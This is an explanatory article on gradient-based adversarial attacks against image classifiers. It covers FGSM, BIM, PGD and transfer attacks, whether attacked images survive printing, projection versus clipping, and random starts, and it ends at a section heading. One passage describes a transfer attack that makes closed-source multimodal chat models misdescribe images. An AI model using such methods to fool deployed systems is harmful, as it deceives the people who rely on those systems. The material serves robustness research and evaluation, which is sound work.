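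Although deep networks aren't linear, adversarially trained ones tend to be close to linear around the data, and MultiTargeted worked on them. With the same number of gradient computations, it reduced the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network to 44.05%, compared with 44.51% for well-tuned ordinary PGD. On a second robust CIFAR-10 network, the accuracies were 53.07% and 53.70%. These gains are small, but ordinary PGD had already used 180 random starts per image, and adding more had stopped helping. Targeting only the two highest-scoring wrong classes still beat ordinary PGD on three of four CIFAR-10 networks and all three ImageNet networks.

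On MNIST the order reversed, with 88.43% for MultiTargeted and 88.21% for ordinary PGD. Gowal and colleagues found that this network was far from linear near the digits, so using the computation for more random starts with a single loss worked better.

Croce and Hein came to a similar conclusion across many more defences. They targeted the nine highest-scoring wrong classes, which is all of the wrong classes on CIFAR-10 but fewer than 1% of them on ImageNet. In 35 of 36 comparisons on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, the targeted attack lowered accuracy more than its untargeted version, but on MNIST it was usually weaker. The comparison favours targeting somewhat, because the targeted attack had nine runs and the untargeted one five. They included the nine-target attack in AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that *Robustness Meets Uncertainty* (2026) still uses as its main measure of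 robustness.

Croce and Hein tested several defences, including Wang and Zhang's, and their results help separate the effect of the target from that of the loss. For one CIFAR-10 network, Wang and Zhang had reported 58.6% robust accuracy. Croce and Hein's untargeted attack with cross-entropy loss left 59.1%. Their untargeted attack with a loss based on ratios of logit differences, which rescaling the logits doesn't affect, left 40.3%. Targeting each of the nine incorrect classes in turn reduced accuracy to 33.6%.

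## Why do images made in many steps survive printing and transfer to other models less well?

On digital files, FGSM was the weakest of the three attacks and the least-likely-class method was the strongest. Kurakin and colleagues found that this order reversed when they printed the images and photographed them with a phone. At ε = 16, Inception v3 correctly labelled 36.4% of the photographed FGSM images, 49.0% of the BIM images and 60.0% of the least-likely-class images.

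### The photo experiment

Robots and phone apps receive images through a camera, which never reproduces pixel values exactly, but earlier studies of attacks on neural networks had mostly assumed that the attacker could feed a file straight into the classifier. To test whether adversarial images survive being captured by a camera, Kurakin and colleagues printed clean and adversarial images side by side on an office printer and photographed the sheets with a Nexus 5x phone. Software used QR codes in the corners of each sheet to straighten the photo and crop out each picture, and Inception v3 then classified the crops.

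They took the photos by hand in normal indoor light, without carefully controlling the angle or distance, because they wanted variation that might spoil a finely tuned perturbation. They did not adapt the attacks to the camera. Each combination of attack and budget used 102 images, minus those on sheets whose QR codes the software failed to detect (at most 10%).

The network also misclassifies some photos of clean images, so accuracy on the photos doesn't isolate how well the perturbations survive. Kurakin and colleagues therefore defined the destruction rate as the share of successful adversarial images that the network classifies correctly again after they are printed and photographed. An adversarial image counts as successful if the network classifies the clean image correctly and the attacked one wrongly. At ε = 16, for randomly chosen images, the destruction rate was 12.5% for FGSM,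 40.4% for BIM and 72.2% for the least-likely-class method.

These rates are based on few images. FGSM fooled the network on only about 50 of its 102 images, so a single image changes its rate by about two percentage points. That is far too little to explain the gaps at ε = 16, but it could matter for some of the smaller gaps at lower budgets.

### Why choosing the best images backfired

An attacker who has the model can test each adversarial image first and print only the promising ones. To imitate this, Kurakin and colleagues selected images that the network labelled correctly when clean and confidently got wrong after the attack. It had to give some wrong class a probability of at least 0.8, and the true class had to fall outside its top five. The table compares the destruction rates of these preselected images with those of random ones:

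| ε | FGSM, random | FGSM, preselected | BIM, random | BIM, preselected | Least likely class, random | Least likely class, preselected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 61.1% | 49.5% | 71.7% | 80.8% | 82.1% | 93.1% |
| 4 | 46.7% | 32.4% | 52.4% | 77.5% | 90.3% | 91.9% |
| 8 | 33.3% | 14.6% | 52.1% | 64.7% | 86.3% | 88.9% |
| 16 | 12.5% | 5.1% | 40.4% | 60.0% | 72.2% | 87.5% |

At every budget, preselection helped FGSM and hurt both iterative methods. Kurakin and colleagues had not expected this, and suggested that iterative methods often reach very high confidence through "subtle co-adaptations", pixel changes that work only in an exact combination, which the camera then disturbs.

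FGSM computes only one gradient, so it can't adjust its pixel changes to one another. When an FGSM image makes a model confidently wrong, the loss has probably risen a long way in a simple direction, and small camera errors won't undo that. BIM keeps raising the loss after the label has changed, so it easily produces images that the model misclassifies with high confidence. High confidence is therefore weak evidence that a BIM image will withstand camera errors.

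The size of the perturbation may matter too. FGSM changes pixels by the full amount allowed, while BIM changes many of them by much less, and printing and photographing an image hides small changes more easily. But size alone doesn't explain why the BIM images that the model misclassified most confidently survived less often than the average BIM image.

Kurakin and colleagues also applied simpler transformations one at a time to adversarial versions of 1,000 images at ε = 16. Changing the brightness or contrast destroyed fewer than 5% of the FGSM and BIM images and fewer than 20% of the least-likely-class images. Blur, added noise and JPEG compression destroyed up to 80% or 90% of the iterative images. This fits the idea of co-adapted pixels, because a brightness change shifts all the pixel values together, whereas blur, noise and compression change neighbouring pixels relative to each other.

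### From one network to another

An image made with one network's gradients can also fool another network. An attacker can therefore attack a model whose weights are secret (a black-box attack) by making images on a source model and using them against the target. Kurakin and colleagues tested several of their printed images on a phone app that ran a different classifier, and these fooled it as well.

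In their follow-up paper, they measured this transfer on digital files. They attacked each of their four networks at ε = 16 and tested the images on the other three. The table below covers images made on the first Inception v3. The transfer rate is the share of images fooling the source network that also fooled the target, counting only images the source labelled correctly before the attack. The last column instead counts all the target's mistakes on the 1,000 attacked images.

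| Attack | Transfer rate to the second Inception v3 | Transfer rate to Inception v4 | Error rate of the second Inception v3 on all attacked images |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 56% | 47% | 52% |
| BIM | 46% | 33% | 51% |
| Least likely class | 13% | 9% | 32% |

BIM's transfer rate is ten points below FGSM's, but BIM fooled the source network on more images, so more of them could transfer. An attacker who sent every image without first checking whether it fooled the source network would have done almost equally well with either method. Across all twelve pairs of networks, FGSM's error rate was 1 to 10 points higher than BIM's. The least-likely-class method did much worse on both measures. Inception v3 mislabels about 22% of clean images, so this attack added only about ten points to its error rate.

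Kurakin and colleagues suggested that iterative attacks may transfer poorly because they overfit to the source network's exact parameters, but they did not test this. They concluded that single-step attacks are best for black-box use, and that the poor transfer of iterative attacks gives models some indirect protection.

The two-pixel example shows how such overfitting could work. With the loss 2a + b − 3ab, FGSM ended at (1, 1) and BIM at (1, −1). Suppose a second network has the loss 2a + b − 0.5ab. Its gradient at the clean image is the same, but its pixels interact less. FGSM's image raises this loss by 2.5, and BIM's by only 1.5, because BIM had lowered the second pixel to exploit an interaction that is much weaker in the second network.

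In 2017, Dong and colleagues ran I-FGSM, their version of BIM, against Inception v3 for one to ten steps. As they added steps, the resulting images fooled other networks less and less often.

They also attacked three networks at once by averaging their logits, and tested the images on a fourth. If iterative attacks transfer poorly because they fit one network too closely, using several source networks should help them, and it did. With Inception v3 as the fourth network, I-FGSM fooled it on 72.1% of images and FGSM on 45.7%. I-FGSM also did better than FGSM when each of the other three networks was used for testing instead. So the 2016 advice to use single-step attacks depended on having only one source network.

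### Momentum and random resizing

Dong and colleagues compared making an adversarial image to training a model. The source networks play the part of the training data, and transfer corresponds to how well the result generalises. On this view, techniques that help models generalise should also help attacks transfer. One such technique is momentum, which carries part of each earlier update into the next one. Their attack, MI-FGSM, replaces the current gradient with a running total g, which starts at zero:

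gₜ₊₁ = μ · gₜ + ∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, y) / ‖∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, y)‖₁

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + α · sign(gₜ₊₁)

Dividing by the L1 norm puts the gradients of different steps on the same scale. The decay factor μ sets how much the earlier gradients count. Transfer was best near μ = 1, where g is the unweighted sum of all the scaled gradients so far. The update to a pixel reverses direction only when this sum changes sign at that pixel, so one unusual gradient rarely reverses it.

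Dong and colleagues measured the angle between successive perturbations and found that MI-FGSM's direction was steadier than I-FGSM's. They think this helps the attack escape small regions where only the source network makes a mistake. They also note that steadier movement increases the perturbation's Euclidean length, which may itself help transfer. That would fit a 2016 result from Kurakin and colleagues. When they raised ε from 8 to 16, each attack fooled the source network on fewer than 1% more images, but the number of images that transferred grew by more than 20%.

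Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity*, borrowed data augmentation instead. At each step, with probability 0.5, their attack enlarges the image to a random size and pads it with zeros in a random arrangement before computing the gradient. The pixels then reach the network in slightly different positions each time, so a perturbation that needs exact positions gains little. (An earlier method had averaged gradients over random transformations so that images would survive them, which is closer to the printing problem, but it assumed access to the target model.)

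Both groups made images on Inception v3 and tested them on Inception v4. These are the shares that fooled the second network:

| Attack | Dong and colleagues, ε = 16 | Xie and colleagues, ε = 15 |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 28.2% | 23.5% |
| I-FGSM | 22.8% | 14.8% |
| I-FGSM with random resizing | not tested | 35.5% |
| MI-FGSM | 48.8% | 36.6% |
| MI-FGSM with random resizing | not tested | 63.9% |

The columns use different images, budgets and numbers of steps, so results are comparable only within a column. All the iterative attacks fooled Inception v3, the source network, on at least 99.9% of images, so better transfer did not make them weaker against it.

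MI-FGSM did even better with several source networks. Images made on three networks fooled Inception v3 87.9% of the time. Tramèr and colleagues had designed a defence against transferred attacks that trains a model on attack images from other networks. Models trained this way were harder to fool, and MI-FGSM images made on six other networks fooled three of them 23% to 40% of the time. Dong and colleagues used MI-FGSM to win both the untargeted and the targeted attack contests at the NIPS 2017 machine-learning conference.

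### Transfer attacks since 2025

Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) benchmarked more than one hundred transfer attacks in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*. They made the images on a ResNet-50 at ε = 16 and tested them on that model and twelve others, five of which had defences. The iterative attacks in the table below all took ten steps. The published averages include the ResNet-50, which favours iterative attacks, so the last column leaves it out.

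| Attack | Success on the ResNet-50 | Average success on the twelve other models |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 49.2% | 28.7% |
| I-FGSM | 99.6% | 21.7% |
| MI-FGSM | 99.9% | 33.1% |
| MI-FGSM with random resizing | 98.7% | 45.6% |
| MEF | 99.3% | 75.7% |
| OPS | 99.8% | 90.4% |

MEF searches for images surrounded by a region of high loss, since a narrow peak in one network's loss is unlikely to exist in another's. OPS computes its gradients under many random transformations and perturbations. Plain I-FGSM still transfers worse than FGSM, as it did in 2016, but the best iterative attacks now transfer about three times as well as FGSM.

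Attacks with the same number of steps can require different amounts of computation. Wang and colleagues point out that many recent attacks compute gradients on several altered copies of the image at every step, and they ask researchers to report this computation. They also found that several newer methods don't outperform older ones under identical settings. They add that some studies test images as floating-point numbers, although a real attacker would usually have to save them as image files first, and they recommend that researchers do the same.

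Adding steps can still reduce transfer. *Rethinking Audio-Visual Adversarial Vulnerability from Temporal and Modality Perspectives* (2025) found that I-FGSM transferred less well between models that process sound and video as the number of iterations increased. Momentum lessened this decline, but enough steps still lowered transfer. *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability* (2025) likewise reports that some attacks need a carefully tuned number of iterations, because too many make the accumulated gradient harmful.

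Targeted images remain the hardest to transfer. Wang and colleagues ran targeted attacks for 300 steps, and the best attack had an average success rate of 53% on the twelve other models. Its success rate was at least 75% on most of the undefended models but below 3% on four of the five defended ones.

In *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026) tried to make commercial chat models describe a target picture instead of the one they received. Their attack uses several open image encoders at once, the networks that turn a picture into numbers for a larger model. It moves the image's encoding towards that of the target picture, randomly varying brightness and colour balance along the way. They found that it consistently outperformed leading transfer attacks on both open and commercial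 models.

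## Is clipping pixel values the same as projecting onto the allowed set?

Every iterative attack needs a way to bring an image back when a step carries it out of the allowed set. Kurakin and colleagues called theirs Clip. In 2017 Mądry and colleagues wrote the same loop with a projection, Π, in its place:

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, y)) )

"Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks" describes multi-step FGSM as "essentially projected gradient descent" on the negative loss, since raising the loss is the same as lowering its negative. Under an L∞ budget, clipping each pixel (Clip) and projecting onto the allowed set (Π) always return the same image. Under other budgets, they can give different results, and an attacker who confuses them may exceed the budget or leave part of it unused.

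### The nearest allowed point

The Euclidean projection of a point z onto a set S is the point of S closest to z:

Π(z) = the x′ in S that minimises (z₁ − x′₁)² + (z₂ − x′₂)² + … + (zₙ − x′ₙ)²

If z is already in S, it is its own nearest point, so projection leaves it unchanged. If S contains its own boundary and is convex, meaning it contains the line segment between any two of its points, then exactly one point in S is nearest to z. The L∞ ball, the L2 ball, the set of valid images and any overlap between them are all convex.

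The projection uses Euclidean distance even when the budget is L∞. In L∞ distance, the nearest point may not be unique. If each of two pixels may change by at most 2 and a step produces the change (3, 0), then every change (2, b) with b between −1 and 1 is at L∞ distance 1 from it. In Euclidean distance, the only nearest point is (2, 0), which leaves the second pixel unchanged.

### Why the L∞ projection is a clip

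Take one pixel value, with clean value X, on the 0 to 255 scale. The ball requires the new value x′ to lie between X − ε and X + ε, and a valid image requires it to lie between 0 and 255. The two conditions combine into one interval:

max(0, X − ε) ≤ x′ ≤ min(255, X + ε)

The interval always contains X, so it is never empty. Call its ends l and u.

The condition on one pixel doesn't involve any other pixel, and the squared distance is a sum with one term per pixel. The sum is therefore smallest when every term is as small as its own interval permits. For a single pixel that the step has moved to z, the term (z − x′)² is smallest at x′ = z if z lies in the interval, at l if z lies below it, and at u if z lies above it. In one formula:

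x′ = min(u, max(l, z)) = min(255, X + ε, max(0, X − ε, z))

The right-hand side is the definition of Clip that Kurakin and colleagues printed in 2016. For a budget of ε = 8, it gives these results:

| Clean value X | Allowed range | Value after the step | Value after clipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 242 to 255 | 257 | 255 |
| 250 | 242 to 255 | 251 | 251 |
| 250 | 242 to 255 | 240 | 242 |
| 100 | 92 to 108 | 110 | 108 |
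| 100 | 92 to 108 | 104 | 104 |
| 100 | 92 to 108 | 91 | 92 |

The attacker can darken the brighter pixel by 8 but brighten it by only 5. The limits of the brightness scale don't affect the range for the pixel at 100.

Some programs clip twice, once to the ball and once to the valid range. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (Liang et al., 2023) proves that either order gives the exact projection for L∞. If the step takes the pixel at 250 to 260, clipping to the ball first gives 258 and then 255. Clipping to the valid range first gives 255, which is already in the ball. The orders agree because both intervals contain the clean value and therefore overlap.

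The argument holds as long as each pixel has its own interval, so the limits can differ from pixel to pixel. Biggio and Roli (2017) point out in *Wild Patterns* that an attacker can protect part of a picture, such as the background behind an object, by setting both limits for those pixels to their clean values. Clipping then restores those pixels after every step.

### Where clipping and projecting part ways

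Suppose the budget limits the Euclidean length of the change to 2, and a step produces the change (3, 4), which has length 5. Projection multiplies it by 2/5, giving (1.2, 1.6), which is at distance 3 from (3, 4). No allowed change can be closer, since a change of length at most 2 and one of length 5 must be at least 5 − 2 = 3 apart.

Clamping each coordinate to 2 gives (2, 2) instead. That is closer to (3, 4), at a distance of 2.24, but it lies outside the ball because its length is 2.83. The largest possible excess grows with the number of pixels. On a 784-pixel MNIST digit, a change that reached the clamp's limit at every pixel would be 28 times as long as the ball's radius. A tighter clamp, at 1.41 for two pixels, would keep every change inside the ball, but it would rule out allowed changes such as (2, 0).

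Shrinking the whole change until it fits is also a mistake under an L∞ limit. If the limit is 2, the projection of (3, 4) is (2, 2), while shrinking gives (1.5, 2). The shrunken change is allowed, but it is farther from (3, 4) and leaves a quarter of the first pixel's budget unused.

The L2 case gets harder when the image must also stay valid. Shrinking the change and then clipping the pixels always produces an allowed image, because clipping only moves pixels towards their clean values and so can't make the change longer. Clipping first and then shrinking also produces an allowed image, because shrinking moves every pixel towards its clean value, which is valid. Liang and colleagues prove both facts and show that neither order always gives the nearest allowed point.

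A two-pixel example shows how clipping differs from projection. The clean image has pixel values 0.7 and 0.2 on a 0 to 1 scale, so the first pixel can rise by at most 0.3. The L2 budget is 0.5, and the proposed change is (0.6, 0.45), which has length 0.75.

| Method | Resulting change | Length | Distance from the proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shrink, then clip pixels | (0.30, 0.30) | 0.42 | 0.335 |
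| Clip pixels, then shrink | (0.28, 0.42) | 0.50 | 0.324 |
| Exact projection | (0.30, 0.40) | 0.50 | 0.304 |

The first method shrinks the second pixel's change to allow for a rise in the first pixel that clipping then removes. Liang and colleagues found that clipping first usually approximates the projection much better, and they report that AutoAttack, the set of attacks by Croce and Hein, uses that order. CleverHans, a software library of attacks, also clips first, then applies the budget and clips again to remove rounding errors.

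Under an L1 budget, which limits the sum of the absolute changes, projecting onto the L1 ball and then clipping can leave much of the budget unused. When the proposed changes exceed the budget, the projection subtracts the same amount from the size of every change and sets any change smaller than that amount to zero. For example, if the clean pixels are 0.8 and 0.1, the budget is 1, and the proposed change is (1.0, 0.9), the projection subtracts 0.45 from each change to give (0.55, 0.45). The first pixel can rise by only 0.2 before it reaches the maximum of 1, so clipping leaves (0.2, 0.45), which uses 0.65 of the budget. The exact projection onto the allowed set is (0.2, 0.8), which uses the whole budget because the rest goes to the second pixel.

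Croce and Hein (2021), in *Mind the Box*, found that the two earlier L1 versions of PGD both projected onto the L1 ball and then clipped the pixel values, which kept the attacks from reaching part of the allowed set. They ran these attacks and their own new one with both this method and the exact projection, using 100 iterations on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and two robust networks. In almost all cases, the exact projection led to higher loss and lower robust accuracy. It improved their own attack a lot and the older ones slightly. The exact projection also takes about as long to compute as projecting and then clipping.

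They attribute the difference between norms to the size of the budgets. The usual L1 budget on CIFAR-10 is 12, compared with 0.5 for L2 and 8/255 for L∞, while no pixel value can change by more than 1. Many L1 changes therefore reach the limits of the brightness scale, but few L∞ changes do.

Under some budgets, the nearest allowed point isn't unique. *Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks* (2019) limits the number of pixels that may change. It first clamps each pixel to its own limits, but the full projection can't be done one pixel at a time, because whether a pixel may change depends on the others. If only one of two pixels may change and the proposed change is (3, 3), then (3, 0) and (0, 3) are equally near. Liang and colleagues note that for most other measures of distance, including those that compare images by a network's internal features, there is no formula for the projection.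 Standard PGD can't run with these measures, so they use a general-purpose optimiser.

### Two mistaken accounts of the difference

Under an L∞ budget, clipping each pixel to within ε of its original value is the same as projecting the image onto the ε-ball. Tuna, Catak and Eskil present BIM and PGD under this budget in two 2021 papers, *Closeness and Uncertainty Aware Adversarial Examples Detection in Adversarial Machine Learning* and *Exploiting Epistemic Uncertainty of the Deep Learning Models to Generate Adversarial Samples*. Yet both papers say that PGD, unlike BIM, projects the image "back onto the ε-ball of input sample, instead of clipping". They also list PGD's random starting point, which is a real difference.

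Their formula for BIM may have encouraged the mistake. It applies Clip to the step alone and adds the result to the clean image:

x + Clip( α · sign(gradient at the previous image) )

Taken literally, this formula never accumulates steps. Every image it produces is within α of the clean one, so with α = 1 and ε = 8 the attack could change each pixel by at most 1, however many steps it took, even though changes of up to 8 are allowed. The formula probably contains a notation error, since the surrounding text describes several small steps. Kurakin and colleagues add the step to the previous image and clip the sum.

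Zhang (2025) makes the opposite mistake in the lecture slides *Adversarial Attacks*, giving BIM's update without Clip. Zhang warns that after many steps the image "may violate the constraint", and presents PGD as the repair because it truncates any change larger than ε. The warning is fair for the update on the slide, but Kurakin and colleagues clip after each step to keep the intermediate images in the ε-neighbourhood of the original.

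The two accounts also contradict each other. In one, BIM clips and PGD does something else, while in the other PGD clips and BIM doesn't. CleverHans implements both attacks in a single class with the same clipping code and distinguishes them by the random start.

### Projection before 2016

Gradient attacks with a projection are older than BIM. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2013), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, attacked classifiers that sort inputs into legitimate and malicious ones by a score, with negative scores meaning legitimate. Starting from a malicious input, their algorithm repeats these operations:

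1. Compute the gradient of the objective and scale it to length 1.
2. Move a distance t against it, which lowers the score.
3. If the new point is farther than d_max from the original input, project it onto the boundary of the permitted region.
4. Stop when the objective hardly improves any more.

The objective can include a second term that moves the input towards regions where legitimate examples are common. Biggio and colleagues added this term because a classifier's score is unreliable far from any data, and descent without it could end up in such a region and fail to evade detection. They demonstrated the attack against support vector machines and neural networks, using handwritten digits and malicious PDF files.

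The permitted region also need not be a ball. An attacker can easily add content to a malicious PDF but can't safely remove it, so each feature can only increase from its original value. Its allowed values again form an interval, with the original value as the lower bound.

Biggio and Roli later wrote that Mądry and colleagues had "independently re-discovered" iterative attacks based on projected gradients. Biggio is also an author of the 2013 attack, but its algorithm supports their judgement, since the third step includes the projection. Mądry and colleagues don't cite the 2013 paper, but they didn't present projection as their own idea. They called PGD the standard method for large-scale constrained optimisation and cited Kurakin and colleagues' follow-up paper for the attack's formula.

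The optimisation method goes back to the 1960s. According to the University of Washington's course notes *The Gradient Projection Algorithm*, Allen Goldstein of that university pioneered it in 1964, the year of Goldstein's two-page *Convex programming in Hilbert space*. To minimise a function f over a closed convex set, it repeats

xₖ₊₁ = Π( xₖ − aₖ · ∇f(xₖ) )

where aₖ is the step size. The natural place for such a method to stop is a point from which no allowed direction lowers f to a first approximation. If f is convex, any such point is a minimum. An attacker who sets f to the negative loss of a deep network has no such assurance. In the two-pixel example used for BIM, the corner (−1, 1) is such a point, although its loss is only half the maximum.

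### The sign is not in the textbook

Goldstein's method moves along the gradient, so its steps shrink as the function flattens. The L∞ attack uses only the gradient's sign, so every pixel with a non-zero gradient moves by α before the projection. Mądry and colleagues say they use the sign because it makes the step size simpler to choose.

Suppose the loss peaks when a pixel has changed by 3.5 levels. Sign steps of size 1 end up alternating between 3 and 4. If the gradient at a change of c is 3.5 − c, the textbook method with a step size of 0.5 moves the pixel to 1.75, 2.63, 3.06 and 3.28, getting closer to the peak each time. If the gradient is a thousand times smaller, as it might be on an image that the network classifies with great confidence, the first textbook step moves the pixel by less than 0.002, while the sign steps stay the same. A fixed textbook step size that suits one image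 can therefore be useless on another, whereas a sign step of size α moves the pixel by the same fraction of ε on every image.

The sign of the gradient is also the best direction for an L∞ budget, as in FGSM, and the gradient itself is the best direction for L2. For L1, as Croce and Hein explain, the best step changes only the pixel with the largest gradient entry. This makes progress very slow, so CleverHans does not support an L1 budget in its ordinary PGD.

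Combining the step for one norm with the projection for another can make the attack stop at a point that doesn't maximize the loss, even when the loss is linear. For example, if the gradient is (2, 1) everywhere and the L2 budget is 2, sign steps followed by the correct L2 projection move along the diagonal and stop at (1.41, 1.41), where the loss has risen by 4.24. Steps along the gradient stop at (1.79, 0.89), where the loss has risen by 4.47, the maximum for this budget.

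## What did the random start add in 2017, and how much does it help?

BIM always starts at the clean image, so running it again on the same image gives the same result. In 2017, two groups instead started their attacks at a random point near the image. Tramèr and colleagues did this in May to escape a misleading gradient at the clean image, and Mądry and colleagues did it in June to explore more of the ball of allowed perturbations.

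### How training can spoil the gradient

Kurakin and colleagues had adversarially trained an Inception v3 network on images attacked with a single step towards the least likely class, and it seemed to resist such attacks well. Tramèr and colleagues ran the same attack on 10,000 ImageNet images at ε = 16. The adversarially trained network's top-1 error rate was 26.6%, compared with 22.0% on clean images. An ordinary Inception v3 had an error rate of 69.6% under the attack.

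Much of this resistance was false. In single-step adversarial training, the training attacks depend on the network's own gradient, so changing the weights also changes the attacks. Training can therefore reduce the loss in two ways. The network can learn to label every image in the ball correctly, as intended, or its loss can become so sharply curved close to each image that the gradient there points in a poor direction and the single step lands on an image that is easy to classify. In the second case, adversarial examples remain elsewhere in the ball, but an attack that relies on the gradient at the clean image misses them. Researchers call this gradient masking.

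Tramèr and colleagues found several signs of it. A single step reached about 19% of an iterative attack's loss on the ordinary Inception v3 and 7% on the adversarially trained network. The cosine similarity between the two attacks' perturbations fell from 0.13 to 0.02. The adversarially trained network's gradients were larger on average than the ordinary network's (0.17 against 0.10), which suggests that the single step had not weakened simply because the loss had become flat.

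Another sign was that images made on an undefended Inception v4 raised the trained network's error rate to 36.3% when transferred to it. An attacker who knows a network's weights should do at least as well as one who doesn't, so a white-box attack that does worse is probably using a bad gradient.

### One random step, then one gradient step

If the loss is badly curved only close to the image, an attacker can move away before computing the gradient. Tramèr and colleagues called this attack R+FGSM:

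x′ = x + ρ · s

x″ = x′ + (ε − ρ) · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x′, y))

Each entry of s is +1 or −1 at random, and ρ is the size of the random step, set to half the budget. At ε = 16, every pixel value moves 8 levels up or down at random, then 8 levels in the direction given by the gradient at the new point. About half of the pixel values end up back where they started, and the other half 16 levels away.

If the loss were perfectly linear, the random moves would cancel out on average, and the gradient step would raise the loss only half as much as FGSM does. So when R+FGSM beats FGSM, the loss must be far from linear near the image.

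For ImageNet, they used the version of the attack that steps towards the least likely class. They compared it with the plain single step and with two gradient steps of half the budget each, without noise. These are the top-1 error rates at ε = 16:

| Network | One gradient step | Random step, then one gradient step | Two gradient steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | 69.6% | 80.0% | 86.3% |
| Inception v4 | 60.2% | 70.5% | 78.5% |
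| Inception ResNet v2 | 50.7% | 56.3% | 69.9% |
| Inception v3, adversarially trained | 26.6% | 64.8% | 58.3% |
| Inception ResNet v2, adversarially trained | 21.4% | 37.5% | 41.6% |

The random step helped against all five networks, by 6 to 10 points on the ordinary ones and by 16 and 38 points on the adversarially trained ones. A second gradient step helped more than the random step on four of the five. The exception was the adversarially trained Inception v3, where a random first step worked better than one along the gradient, even though the random step needs no gradient computation.

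R+FGSM with the true label gave similar results on MNIST. The error rates of three small networks trained on FGSM images rose from 2.2% to 14.8%, from 3.7% to 17.1% and from 25.5% to 47.5% when a random step preceded the FGSM attack. A fourth network, which randomly dropped input pixels during training, had slightly fewer errors with the random step (11.1%) than without it (11.6%). When the researchers retrained that network without dropping pixels, the random step raised its error rate from 4.3% to 40.6%. Dropping pixels had apparently varied the training attacks enough to prevent most of the masking.

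The random step weakens black-box attacks. Images made on Inception v4 caused a 36.3% error rate on the trained Inception v3 without the step and 31.4% with it.

### The attack of June 2017

The formula for PGD in the paper by Mądry and colleagues is the multi-step loop they credit to Kurakin and colleagues, and it has no random start. The random start appears in their experiments, where they wanted to see whether runs from different parts of the ball reach the same loss. They then chose "projected gradient descent starting from a random perturbation" as their attack for MNIST and CIFAR-10. In full, it works as follows:

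1. Add to each pixel value a random amount, drawn uniformly between −ε and +ε.
2. Compute the gradient at the current image, move every pixel value by α according to its sign, and project the result onto the allowed set.
3. Repeat step 2 a fixed number of times.
4. Optionally, go back to step 1 with new random numbers, and keep the best result.

An evaluator who restarts the attack usually counts an image as misclassified if any run changes the model's prediction. Twenty runs of 100 steps take 2,000 gradients per image, but the runs are independent, so an attacker with enough hardware can do them all at once.

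### One pixel, many starts

Suppose an image has a single pixel value, write d for the change to it, and let the budget be ε = 1. The loss, measured from its level at the clean image, is

L(d) = d − 3 · clip(d, −0.1, 0.1)

where clip(d, −0.1, 0.1) is d itself between −0.1 and 0.1 and stays at the nearer of those limits outside them. The slope of this loss is +1 almost everywhere, so the attacker should raise the pixel. Between −0.1 and 0.1, however, the slope is −2. The loss therefore has a small peak of 0.2 at d = −0.1, a dip to −0.2 at d = 0.1, and its maximum of 0.7 at d = 1. The clean image lies in the middle of the misleading stretch, which makes this a miniature case of gradient masking.

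FGSM follows the slope at d = 0, which moves the pixel to −1 and lowers the loss by 0.7. BIM with α = 0.25 steps to −0.25, where the slope is +1, then back to 0, and repeats this forever. Changing the step size doesn't help much, since any α above 0.1 and up to 1 produces the same kind of loop. R+FGSM with a random step of 0.5 lands on 0.5 or −0.5, where the slope is +1. The gradient step then takes the pixel to 1 or back to 0, so the attack finds the maximum half the time. Without noise, two gradient steps of 0.5 take the pixel to −0.5 and back to 0.

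With PGD, the outcome depends on where the run begins:

| Starting point | What happens with α = 0.25 | Share of starts |
|---|---|---|
| Above 0.1 | The pixel climbs to 1 | 45% |
| Between −0.1 and 0.1 | The pixel steps left, returns and loops | 10% |
| Below −0.1, and a step jumps over the whole misleading stretch | The pixel climbs to 1 | 10% |
| Below −0.1, and a step lands inside the stretch | The pixel steps back and loops | 35% |

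A run from −0.88, for example, passes through −0.63, −0.38, −0.13 and 0.12, then climbs to the maximum. A run from −0.80 reaches −0.05, where the slope is negative, so it steps back to −0.30 and keeps alternating between those two points.

One uniform start therefore reaches d = 1 with probability 0.55, given at least eight steps. Five independent runs all fail with probability 0.45⁵, or about 2%, so the attacker finds the maximum 98% of the time. If one run succeeds with probability p, at least one of R independent runs succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᴿ. A few runs are enough when p is about a half. When p is 0.001, twenty runs succeed only 2% of the time, and the attacker needs about 3,000 for a 95% chance of success.

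### Restarts on a robust MNIST network

Mądry and colleagues tested their adversarially trained MNIST network at ε = 0.3 on the 0 to 1 scale, with a step size of 0.01. It labelled 98.8% of clean digits correctly and 95.6% of FGSM images. Under PGD its accuracy was:

| Steps per run | One run | Twenty runs |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 93.2% | 90.4% |
| 100 | 91.8% | 89.3% |

Twenty runs lowered accuracy by 2.5 to 2.8 points, about twice as much as the longer run did. Restarts raised the 40-step attack's extra error from 5.6 points to 8.4, but they needed much more computation per point gained. Going from 40 to 100 steps took 60 more gradients per image and gained 1.4 points, while nineteen more runs of 40 steps took 760 more gradients and gained 2.8.

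These figures compare one random start with twenty, so they are evidence that restarts help. They include no comparison with a start from the clean input, so they leave open whether PGD with a single random start is stronger than BIM.

### A hundred thousand starts

Mądry and colleagues explored the loss inside the ball by running PGD from 100,000 uniformly random points around each of a handful of MNIST and CIFAR-10 test images, on both ordinary and adversarially trained networks, until the loss stopped rising. For each image and network, the final losses were tightly clustered with no extreme outliers, and they were much lower on the adversarially trained networks. The end points, however, were about as far apart as random points in the ball, and the angles between them were close to 90 degrees. Along the line between two end points, the loss fell in the middle but stayed well above the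 loss at a random point. They therefore conjectured that no attack that uses only gradients will find much better maxima than PGD does, but granted that isolated higher peaks could exist.

If an image's final losses cluster around the value at which its label changes, some runs will fool the network and others won't, even though their losses are similar. This is probably how restarts could matter on MNIST, where the losses were so concentrated. The experiment also covered only a few images and one group's networks, and later tests on other defences found widely spread losses.

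### Random starts against clean starts

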